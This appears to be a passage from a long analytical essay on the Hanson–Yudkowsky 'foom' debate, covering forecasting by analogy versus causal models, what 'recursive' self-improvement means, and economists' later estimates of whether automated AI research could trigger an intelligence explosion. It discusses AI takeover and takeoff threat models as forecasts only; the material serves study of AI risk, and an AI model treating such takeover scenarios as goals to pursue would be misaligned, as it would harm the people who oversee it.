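His main example was Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the curve to a time when $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers produce the trend, and that its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. He would not have bet against someone who extended the curve from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would still be human. But if minds that ran a million times faster took over the research, the rate of progress ought to rise, and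 he said he would be "downright indignant" if it fell. On this view, whether a trend is "surface" or "deep" depends on what change the forecaster wants to extend it across.

In a 2013 report reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, Yudkowsky connected this worry with the Lucas critique, an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. The pattern had been real, but it depended on a policy that was not part of its description.

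The Moore's law argument is convincing that faster thinking would speed up progress, but much weaker on by how much. Suppose that thinking takes up half the time needed to develop a new chip, and building and testing take up the other half. Engineers who think a million times faster will then develop chips only about twice as fast. Yudkowsky's prediction that progress would speed up would be correct, but nothing like a foom would follow. To predict a foom, he needed further claims about how much of the work consists of thought.

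### The hammer

Hanson replied the next day, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that "surface" and "inside" were unhelpful labels. He argued that all reasoning uses abstractions, which leave out some details to emphasize others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, a person needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. Its length and conductivity matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. Its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall, and its price matters to an economist.

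Whether something is "similar" to a hammer depends on the purpose. A mask may have the same texture and balance of colours, a likeness that matters to someone decorating a room but is superficial to someone packing a tool kit. Hanson concluded that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the job. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

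Yudkowsky replied in a comment that nobody could have predicted the dawn of life by comparing it to earlier events, although someone who modelled the behaviour of atoms might in principle have done so. He thought a self-improving AI was new in the same way. Hanson replied in exasperation, "Eliezer, have I completely failed to communicate here?" He had written the post to show that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to use abstractions, and Yudkowsky had again presented the choice as one between those two.

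The complaint was fair as a reply to that comment, but it would not have been fair to Yudkowsky's 20 November post, "Whence Your Abstractions?", which discusses the hammer in detail. Hanson had written that the cost of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is very awkward to carry. Anyone who hears this will immediately add shape to the list, because they have pictured trying to fit the pin into the tool kit. They use their knowledge of causes to decide which features belong in the abstraction.

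He also noticed that in Hanson's examples, every conclusion about hammers comes from examining the hammer itself, not from comparing it with other things. The examples therefore do little to support a forecast about AI that starts from farming. Yudkowsky contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One person has seen other men die after drinking it, while another knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles and can predict the death without having seen anyone drink it.

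Hanson did not dispute the tool kit, but replied that everything is new to people at some point and that they make sense of it with abstractions collected from older things. His own abstractions came from the literature on economic growth and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events". By then both men agreed that some abstractions are better than others and that which ones are better depends on the purpose. They still disagreed about what should justify confidence in a choice of abstraction.

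### The two arguments

Hanson completed his case on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can easily invent new abstractions, and most of them are useless.
2. The best way to find the useful ones is to try them on familiar cases, where many people can check the results.
3. Researchers have spent decades doing this with abstractions about economic growth, and nobody has done it with Yudkowsky's.
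4. The event Yudkowsky describes is a sudden speed-up in growth, so abstractions about growth apply to it.
5. A forecast should therefore rely on those abstractions.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from what a category does:

1. To put things in one category is to predict that they will behave alike.
2. Choosing the category well requires some view of what causes the behaviour.
3. Hanson grouped humans, farming, industry and AI by a shared result, a jump in growth, while remaining largely agnostic about the causes.
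4. A self-improving AI would change a cause that stayed nearly constant through farming and industry, namely the human brain.
5. To group it with them therefore comes close to assuming that it will resemble them.

Hanson's third premise is weaker than it sounds, because economists had tested theories of growth only on economies in which all the researchers were human. On 4 December Yudkowsky asked him whether Moore's law would have followed the same path if the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He also asked which tested abstractions would give the answer. Hanson offered his paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which he called "early and crude". Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made machine workers cheaper over time but left out minds that thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add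 to a model before it stopped counting as tested.

Hanson said that economists' simplest models use one quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky answered that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original group would achieve in a hundred times as many years, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. A project whose computers become a hundred times faster can either run more researchers or run the same ones faster, so it must do at least as well as if it could only run them faster. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately, but he did not say how to tell a tested abstraction from an untested one.

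Much of Hanson's forecast also rested on the kind of personal analysis that he wanted others to distrust. The ebook's notes list that paper and his paper on growth modes as unpublished manuscripts. Both used standard tools, but Hanson constructed the series of growth modes himself from a handful of transitions.

Respected abstractions from growth economics have produced very different forecasts, so trusting the field also doesn't settle which of its results to trust. Hanson used growth economics to forecast an economy that doubles in weeks. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, the more sceptical speaker doubts that growth models can extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. Simplifications that are harmless in the setting a model was built for may cause errors outside it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes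 work by the leading growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by only about 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, because "weak links", steps in production that remain slow, hold back the rest.

Hanson acknowledged a drawback of the second premise. Yudkowsky asked how someone living before humans could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions they had already tested. Hanson replied that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to "do a decent job". His rule protects well against bad theories, but a forecaster who follows it strictly may have nothing useful to say about the largest events.

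Yudkowsky's case has a similar weakness. He said he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only in size. But the first replicating molecule had no rivals, and its descendants took over the planet. Grouping AI with the dawn of life therefore nearly assumes a takeover, just as grouping it with farming nearly assumes a shared and fairly orderly transition.

Hanson's category also committed him to less than Yudkowsky suggested. It implies a jump in growth of roughly the size seen before, although Hanson allowed a substantial chance that the series would break. It does not settle locality, the question of whether one project would pull ahead of the rest, on which the two men disagreed most. Hanson thought winners had far larger leads in the earliest transitions than in those to farming and industry, so he needed a separate argument about how easily knowledge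 spreads to say which pattern AI would follow.

Yudkowsky's best point against relying on established theory was that history often fits several theories equally well. He had read some of the growth literature that Hanson and others had recommended, in which one influential model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, say three at a time. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 combinations, which gives 161,700 for a hundred ideas and about 166 million for a thousand. There are soon far more possible ideas than people to explore them, so the number of explorers determines the rate of progress. Yudkowsky observed that any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the data just as well. The data therefore had not confirmed that ideas arise by combination, and he thought anyone who tried to build an AI that way would quickly find out how little the theory explained.

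Hanson asked whether this criticism meant that the field was useless or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky said that he was only using the model as an example and that it might be perfectly good economics. The criticism applies at least as strongly to Yudkowsky's theory, which he described as having many parameters that history does not determine.

### Hanson's test of the theory

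In June, Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", using a ranking of innovations that he read into the theory. New dominant optimizers, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or a full AI, ranked highest. Changes in how an existing optimizer works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, ranked second, and ordinary innovations that open the way to others ranked last. If the ranking was right, the largest jumps in growth should have followed the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the other jumps should have been much smaller.

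The major events in the fossil record gave this ranking little support, and the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in that record than those events. Hanson added that the record is poor and that nobody should expect a close match.

Hanson thought that more recent history gave a clearer test. On Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of humans ought to have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson's own figures put the increase at about 150 times for humans, 250 for farming and 60 for industry, so the first jump was smaller than the second and not much larger than the third. However, the figure of 150, which counts most heavily against Yudkowsky, is the least reliable of the three because it compares two different quantities, the growth of animal brains and the growth of the human population.

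Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he was "being perhaps a bit overinterpreted here" and that farming had not crossed his mind when he thought about major innovations. He then applied his theory to it. Learning that seeds grow into crops had no direct effect on how well people solved problems. The larger population that farming supported mattered more. Farmers may have thought slightly worse than hunters because they ate badly, but there were many more of them thinking, and taxes on their surplus crops later supported cities and specialists.

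The two measures therefore describe the shift to farming differently. On Hanson's, the growth rate became about 250 times higher, and most of the change was complete once farmers had displaced hunters. Yudkowsky's gives no figure. On his measure, more minds were at work, and then some of them could specialize, which may have been the more important improvement. If a village doubled its grain but had no new ideas, it would have grown on Hanson's measure but hardly changed on Yudkowsky's.

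Hanson was not satisfied, and quoted Yudkowsky's earlier statement that after a change such as sex or science, history enters a new epoch and "everything proceeds faster from there". He asked whether Yudkowsky had meant that actual speed-ups tended to follow such changes and, if there was no such link in the past, why we should expect one in the future. These were fair questions, because the quoted sentence does sound like a claim about observable history.

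Yudkowsky answered more fully five months later in "Observing Optimization", explaining that he cared about how fast new designs replace old ones. He expected sex to have raised both that speed and the limit on how complex an organism could be. But he did not think either effect would necessarily show up in the fossil record, and he could not say whether sex should lead to more species or fewer.

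Yudkowsky pointed out that biologists had run into the same trouble. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams questioned the usual measures of evolutionary progress. A liver fluke, a parasitic worm, passes through a swimming stage, several stages inside a snail, a dormant stage on a blade of grass and an adult stage inside a sheep. Its life cycle is much more complicated than a frog's, but few people would call the fluke more advanced. In Yudkowsky's business example, a machine cuts a factory's costs by 30%. If competition is strong enough, customers get all the benefit and the owners are no richer, so an investor who looked only at profits would miss a real improvement.

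These examples show why population and output are poor measures of design, but they do not supply a better measure for the past, so the test ended without a result. It did not refute the theory, because Yudkowsky had never committed himself to the predictions, and it did not support the theory either. Hanson had said the theory was untested, and it remained so.

### What could have changed their minds

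By the definitions set out earlier, this was mostly a framing dispute. The two men accepted nearly the same history. Without the words "analogy", "surface" and "singularity", they would still have disagreed about how much one can learn from a few past transitions once an important cause has changed, and no single fact about farming could settle that. The dispute still had factual consequences, because it helps explain why their estimates of how likely a sudden takeover was differed so much.

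Both men indicated what might have changed their minds. Hanson wanted to see Yudkowsky's abstractions work on ordinary cases first. Yudkowsky noted that biologists could test his guess about population size and the speed of evolution in a laboratory. A successful test would have provided the kind of nearby evidence Hanson wanted, but it would have been a small step towards a conclusion about AI.

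Yudkowsky said that he might have to discard his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data and made testable predictions. A list of growth modes was not enough, because it recorded what had happened but not why. He also wondered how the two methods had done in past cases where a trend and a causal argument led to opposite predictions. He could not think of a good example, but said he might just not know enough history. A collection of such cases would have tested both men's methods without the wait for an advanced AI.

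In "Foom Debate, Again", Hanson later put his position more mildly, saying he had never meant that one analogy was true and all the others false. He preferred abstractions that a substantial community had found useful on related problems, and for a foom he thought most of those should come from the study of economic growth. He also continued to rely on the series of growth modes, by then to support a conclusion about safety as well as one about growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as inferring from past trends that the next transition would last roughly a decade, whereas in 2008 he had expected "a few years at most". He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals.

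### Ngo's objection in 2021

The argument about method came up again in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, began a series of online conversations about advanced AI. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, an optimizer that keeps improving itself, and that such abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. He thought AI would probably make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

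Yudkowsky did not accept that messiness was the problem. He replied that calling the world messy is of little use unless one can also say which way the mess will push events. His mistake, he said, was different. In 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful argument against Hanson. Meanwhile AI advanced in what he called a more boring way, as researchers trained systems with far more computing power. His arguments could still be true of self-improvement, but this other kind of progress had come first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build its product.

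Ngo and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on this point. Ngo observed that a forecast based on self-improvement also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument can be right about self-improvement and still wrong about the future. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that forecasters should learn to state such premises out loud. His concession supports part of Hanson's original warning, that an accurate theory of one mechanism can be a poor guide if other mechanisms matter more. But Yudkowsky did not think it helped Hanson's forecast, because he thought the rapid progress had also undermined Hanson's reasons for expecting AI to improve slowly.

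Ngo and Yudkowsky then argued about evidence, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had. This time Yudkowsky was using expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants it and how likely it is, to reason about what very capable AI systems would do. Ngo asked for examples of predictions that the theory had got right in advance. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are nearly the only reliable protection against this.

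Yudkowsky answered that the theory's main predictions were too obvious to impress anyone, since they were that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He added that there were only two major examples of general optimizers to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that everyone already knew how both had turned out. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it more worrying that the theory had yielded no new predictions about either. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who makes a best guess at which way is north and walks on, with less confidence than a map would justify. Acting on a best guess is reasonable under uncertainty, but it gives other people little reason to act on the same guess.

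A reader made this last point in the online discussion *interpreting yudkowsky on deep vs shallow knowledge*. Yudkowsky had told his opponents that they could not understand his conclusions without doing work he had already done. The reader objected that "science just is publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it". Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had published a great deal of his reasoning and that a determined reader could check it. They also discussed Albert Einstein, whom Yudkowsky had used as an example of how far a thinker can get by reasoning from principles. Einstein did narrow down the possible theories of gravity this way, but he also spent more than a year on a wrong approach, which he gave up partly because his calculations did not match the observed orbit of Mercury.

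## Recursion: one word with two meanings

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to take off because its improvement would be "recursive". Hanson replied that ordinary economies are full of recursion and seldom take off. In early December 2008 they spent two days trying to agree on what the word meant. Much of the dispute was verbal, but it also raised the substantive question of how strongly a better machine speeds up the work of making the next one. Neither man could put a number on that effect in 2008, though economists have since tried.

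### Hockey sticks

On 3 December Yudkowsky repeated that only a narrow range of outcomes would look gradual to people. He thought an AI would seem either stuck or explosive, and that predicting one or the other was not very radical.

Hanson answered on 4 December in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. A hockey stick is a sales forecast that stays flat and then shoots up. He imagined a start-up that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two classes. In the slow class its investors lose most of a million dollars, and in the fast class they make billions, so even a 0.1% chance of the fast class seems to justify the investment. But very few million-dollar investments return billions. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, and few grow a thousandfold. Hanson concluded that the share of possible models that explode is weak evidence of how often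 real things do.

Hanson took "recursive" growth to mean that one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, other things being equal. Standard growth theory has many examples. A larger population contains more inventors, cheaper transport lets factories serve bigger markets, and cheaper information storage lets firms track and reward more of what their workers do.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. He pointed out that demand for Microsoft's and Google's products had taken off, so no universal law of diminishing returns could rule out a takeoff. Hanson had asked how often takeoffs happen and had not proposed such a law. He replied that he was "not saying nothing ever explodes".

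Yudkowsky also asked what argument there was for fundamentally diminishing returns. He said many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, the difficulty of running large organizations, regulation and taxes, which he did not expect to hold back a single mind. Hanson replied that people pick the low-hanging fruit first. This is a good answer, because a single mind would also run out of easy improvements. In the same comment, Hanson asked for a precise definition of recursion. Yudkowsky's next comment addressed that request but not the point about low-hanging fruit.

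Yudkowsky said that a recursive scenario contains a new feedback loop, which runs from the final output of a chain of optimizations back to the design of an optimizer near the start of the chain. For example, minds make minds, where previously evolution made them. Hanson objected that his own examples had new feedback loops too. Better transport allows a more specialized economy, including firms that specialize in transport, and those firms improve transport further. This is a new feedback loop, but it does not run back to the design of an optimizer, because better roads help engineers without redesigning them.

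### The reinvested bond

Yudkowsky tried again the next day in "Sustained Strong Recursion", which starts with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 as well. His total earnings after t years are now $100,500t instead of $100,000t. He has used past earnings to raise his income, but only once, so the graph of his total earnings is still a straight line.

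Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. His holdings y then grow by 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% a year:

dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = 100,000e^(0.04t).

They double about every 17 years. If he reinvests once a year instead of continuously, the formula is 100,000 × 1.04^t. After ten years the continuous version gives $149,182 and the yearly version $148,024, so the difference hardly matters here.

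Yudkowsky suggested testing for a strong feedback loop by imagining that $10,000 drops on the friend from the sky and asking whether his future income rises. It would rise if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but not if he always buys the same small bond each year.

In the comments Yudkowsky turned the parable into a general rule. "Adding a recursion" to a process that follows y = F(t) means replacing that equation with dy/dt = F(y), so that the rate of change depends on the current output rather than the output depending on elapsed time. For the bond, y = At becomes dy/dt = Ay, and linear growth becomes exponential. The rule can't be applied by algebra alone, because A is a yearly income in the first equation and an interest rate in the second. One also has to know how the output feeds back.

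### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's second example starts from Moore's law. He imagined that the engineers who design computer chips run as emulations on those chips, as do their customers and the rest of the economy. Robots let them sense and act as fast as they think. He said none of this was realistic, and that it left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion because the minds become faster but no smarter.

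In simplified units, chip speed has followed s = e^t, where t is calendar time. Yudkowsky supposed that progress really depends on y, the amount of time the researchers themselves experience. While the researchers are human, y and t advance together, so past data fit either view equally well. Once the researchers run on the chips, they experience time at the rate s, which gives

dy/dt = s = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t).

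As t approaches the constant C, y goes to infinity. The curve was exponential before, and now it reaches infinity on a definite date.

To put that date on a calendar, suppose chip speed doubles every 18 months of experienced time and the researchers start at human speed. If they move to new chips only when those are twice as fast, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … comes to 36 months. If they instead benefit from every small improvement immediately, the equation is dy/dt = 2^(y/18), and the total time is

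∫₀^∞ 2^(−y/18) dy = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

The continuous version is quicker because the researchers speed up throughout each doubling, not only at the end, so the first doubling takes 13 months instead of 18. Yudkowsky's post gives the continuous equation and then describes steps of 18 and nine months as though they followed from it, but those steps belong to a different model.

Both versions reach infinity only because each trip round the loop takes less time than the one before, with no lower limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a trip the "generation time" and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If three of the 18 months go on chemical processes that faster thinking cannot shorten, the doublings take 18, 10.5 and 6.75 months, and approach three months each. The chips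 eventually get 16 times faster every year, which is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky rules out this kind of delay by assuming fast robots. He added that if hands and senses turned out to be the limit, one should put their rate of improvement into the equation instead.

He also did not claim that infinite computation was possible, and he showed how the method handles a slowdown. Suppose Moore's law would have stalled from 2020 to 2030 in a world of human engineers. The emulations would also stall for ten years, measured in their own subjective time. If they had started at human speed in 2008 and doubled in speed eight times before the stall, they would be running 256 times as fast, and the stall would last about two weeks of calendar time. So the method can accommodate any view of diminishing returns, provided that the researchers' thinking is what limits progress.

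### One more power

Hanson opened the discussion under this post by pointing out that "recursive" could mean either that growth accelerates or that a loop of factors encourage one another. Under the first meaning, it is an open question whether faster researchers studying how to go faster would be recursive. Under the second, whether growth accelerates is still an open question. He also thought the chip model left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include.

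Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and stated his rule about F(t) and F(y). Hanson tried to paraphrase it as "adding one more power to the derivative in the growth equation". Yudkowsky asked how going from e^t to e^y could amount to adding a power, and wondered whether Hanson was picturing the effect wrongly.

On a natural reading, Hanson's paraphrase was correct. Let s be the level of the technology, and suppose it grows as ds/dt = h(s) while the researchers are human. When the researchers run s times as fast, their work takes 1/s of the time, so the right-hand side gains one power of s and the equation becomes ds/dt = s × h(s). Moore's law, in which ds/dt = s, becomes ds/dt = s². Yudkowsky had written his equation in terms of experienced time, where the extra power is hard to see, and neither man noticed that they had described the same change using different variables.

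The two definitions differ in elasticity, economists' term for the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. In Hanson's loops, better technology speeds up research by some amount, so the elasticity of research speed with respect to technology can be any number above zero. In Yudkowsky's chip model, doubling the technology doubles the speed of research, so the elasticity is 1.

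Neither definition determines whether growth explodes. The equations dy/dt = y^a, with different values of a and starting from y = 1, all contain a loop, because a larger y makes y grow faster.

| Exponent a | Solution | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

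Each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. When a is below 1, y keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. When a equals 1, growth is exponential. When a is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and in the last row y reaches infinity at t = 1.

Hanson wrote that there are loops of encouraging factors "that do not result in accelerating growth". Yudkowsky likewise said that his transformation "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick" and can stay stuck for a billion years if the output is flat. He also said that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original, which is not true in general. If technology would have improved as √t without recursion, researchers who start at human speed and run on their own products will improve it linearly, which is faster but not an explosion.

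### The Intel test

Hanson also argued that if recursion is a change from one type of equation to another, a system either has it or lacks it. He asked why Yudkowsky had then called Engelbart "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky repeated that Engelbart's tools had done too little to speed up the development of better tools, and compared them to bonds with a low interest rate.

This answer depends on strength, as does a thought experiment in the post itself. A reader, Tim Tyler, had repeatedly argued that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky imagined two changes at Intel, the chip maker. In one, its engineers have to work on computers from 1998. In the other, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they gain the speed but none of the knowledge. He guessed that neither would matter much, and that chips would double in speed every 19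 months in the first case and every 17 in the second, instead of every 18. He invited anyone who worked there to correct him. By contrast, if the emulated researchers receive chips from six doublings ahead, their progress by the calendar becomes 64 times as fast.

Hanson observed that the Intel discussion contained no differential equation, and that Yudkowsky seemed to have gone back to asking whether X helps Y grow and Y helps X. Yudkowsky replied that recursion was a way in which two versions of a system differ, not something true or false of a single system. For Intel, he said, the question was whether much better computers would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson said he did not know where to draw the line between "tremendous" and "fractional". He allowed that Yudkowsky might be able to define it in a very simple model, but did not see how to extend the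 definition to more realistic ones.

That was a reasonable request, and Yudkowsky's own guess is enough to start answering it. Computers that double in speed every 18 months become about 100 times faster in ten years. If a change of that size shortens or lengthens the doubling time by one month, the elasticity of chip progress with respect to computer speed is only about 0.012.

If Moore's law would otherwise stay exactly exponential, even this tiny feedback raises the exponent from 1 to 1.012, and any exponent above 1 means an explosion. But the explosion would arrive after about 26 ÷ 0.012 months, or roughly 180 years, and some physical limit would presumably stop it first. So an exponent above 1 is not enough for a foom on any timescale Yudkowsky had in mind.

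### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky came round to asking for numerical curves in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which he announced as the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves and say which possible curves it thinks history has ruled out. He called the quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further effort becomes available to a mind when it spends effort on improving itself.

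The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's 2013 announcement of the report, notes that several people had written such formulas for economic or technological growth but few had tried to treat Good's idea formally. Some related equations were older than the debate. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 had modelled AI workers who speed up Moore's law.

An example from Yudkowsky's post shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. The brains of human ancestors grew over time. Yudkowsky thought this growth was better evidence that larger brains had become more worth having, presumably because their wiring had improved. He thought it was weaker evidence of how much extra intelligence a given amount of extra brain provides. The report posed its main questions as open problems, in the hope that economists would take them up.

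### From a word to a parameter

When economists did take them up, they found the same problem with the word. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. This is close to Hanson's sense. Others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for growth that keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed.

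Most recent estimates use an equation that Chad Jones, the growth economist, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

For AI, A is the quality of the software, often measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is Hanson's low-hanging fruit effect.

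If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β). The feedback adds λ to the exponent. This is Hanson's "one more power", reduced or increased according to how well researchers work in parallel. Growth explodes if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β > 1.

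A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how close the two outcomes can be. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same computers can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples each time, to six and then 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If it rises by only half each time, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the number of AIs reaches infinity at eight months. In both cases, AI improves AI and ideas get harder to find.

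### Estimates of the returns

Until AI can do all the research, researchers have to estimate r from the history of human research. Roughly, they compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If each doubling of cumulative effort has produced more than one doubling of software quality, r is above 1.

| Estimate | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
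| Image recognition, cited by Forethought | number of researchers | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Image recognition, game-playing and similar learning, and language models, by Ho and Whitfill | number of papers or their authors | 1.2 to 1.9 (widest limits 0.4 to 3.2) |
| OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, by Ho and Whitfill | staff and computing power | about 0.96 |
| Leading AI companies, by Cunningham and colleagues | staff and computing power | about 1 |

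Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Its best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. To reach that range, it used its own judgement, rather than measurements, to allow for a factor of up to two for improvements made after a model's main training and another factor of up to two for new abilities.

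The second and third rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill give reasons to distrust their figures. Counts of papers on language models miss ideas from other areas of research, such as a technique that the designers of today's language models took from image recognition, and company data miss academic research. The figure for OpenAI divides software growth of 1.1 a year by a weighted average of growth in computing power (1.3) and in staff (0.85), all in natural logarithms. The result is just below the threshold, so a small error in any of these numbers could put it above.

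Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what the higher estimates would mean. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks. Software quality becomes infinite at about 19 months. They warn that the model breaks down in that limit, and that economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

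A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, although Jones introduced λ to allow for researchers getting in one another's way. Only the ratio of λ to β can be inferred from steady growth rates. With the same ratio and λ set to 1, β is 0.72, the exponent falls to 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. There is still an explosion, but its timing depends on λ, which the data barely constrain.

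The threshold at r = 1 can also mislead in the other direction. Forethought considered a fizzle with r = 0.7, in which software doubles in a month when AI takes over the research. Growth then slows, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the one before, yet software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. The result depends as much on the first speed-up as on the exponent, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the two as separate parameters.

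### Computing power as a missing factor

Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual inputs. In AI research, the most important of these is probably computing power for experiments. Historical estimates of r come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have depended on that increase.

Ho and Whitfill guessed that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. In a standard model where spending shares reflect each input's contribution, extra labour alone then delivers only a third of the benefit. Dividing by three lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1. Of the three ranges, only the one for language models still reaches 1, at its upper end. Forethought only halved its range, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, because AI researchers might design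 better experiments and learn more from small ones.

These adjustments depend on how easily thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds them back, however many there are. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the findings were inconclusive. The result depended on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion.

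Josephson offers some evidence that they must in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), where he reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

A bottleneck need not make progress slow. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. The exact ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, if thought and computing power have equal weight in the formula. That rules out infinite growth, but a year of progress would still fit into less than two weeks.

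### Where the loop stood in 2026

The estimates of r apply when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop when people still do some of the research. They multiplied three elasticities: how software efficiency responds to research effort, how effort responds to more capable AI, and how AI capability responds to more efficient software. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

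They put the first at about 1. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and found that a gain of one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that the later models made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% a point, a little over half of the required 15%.

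This is a modern version of the Intel test, and it draws the line between "tremendous" and "fractional" that Hanson asked for. It relies heavily on one survey, and the authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each extra point has been rising. The result is consistent with a feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

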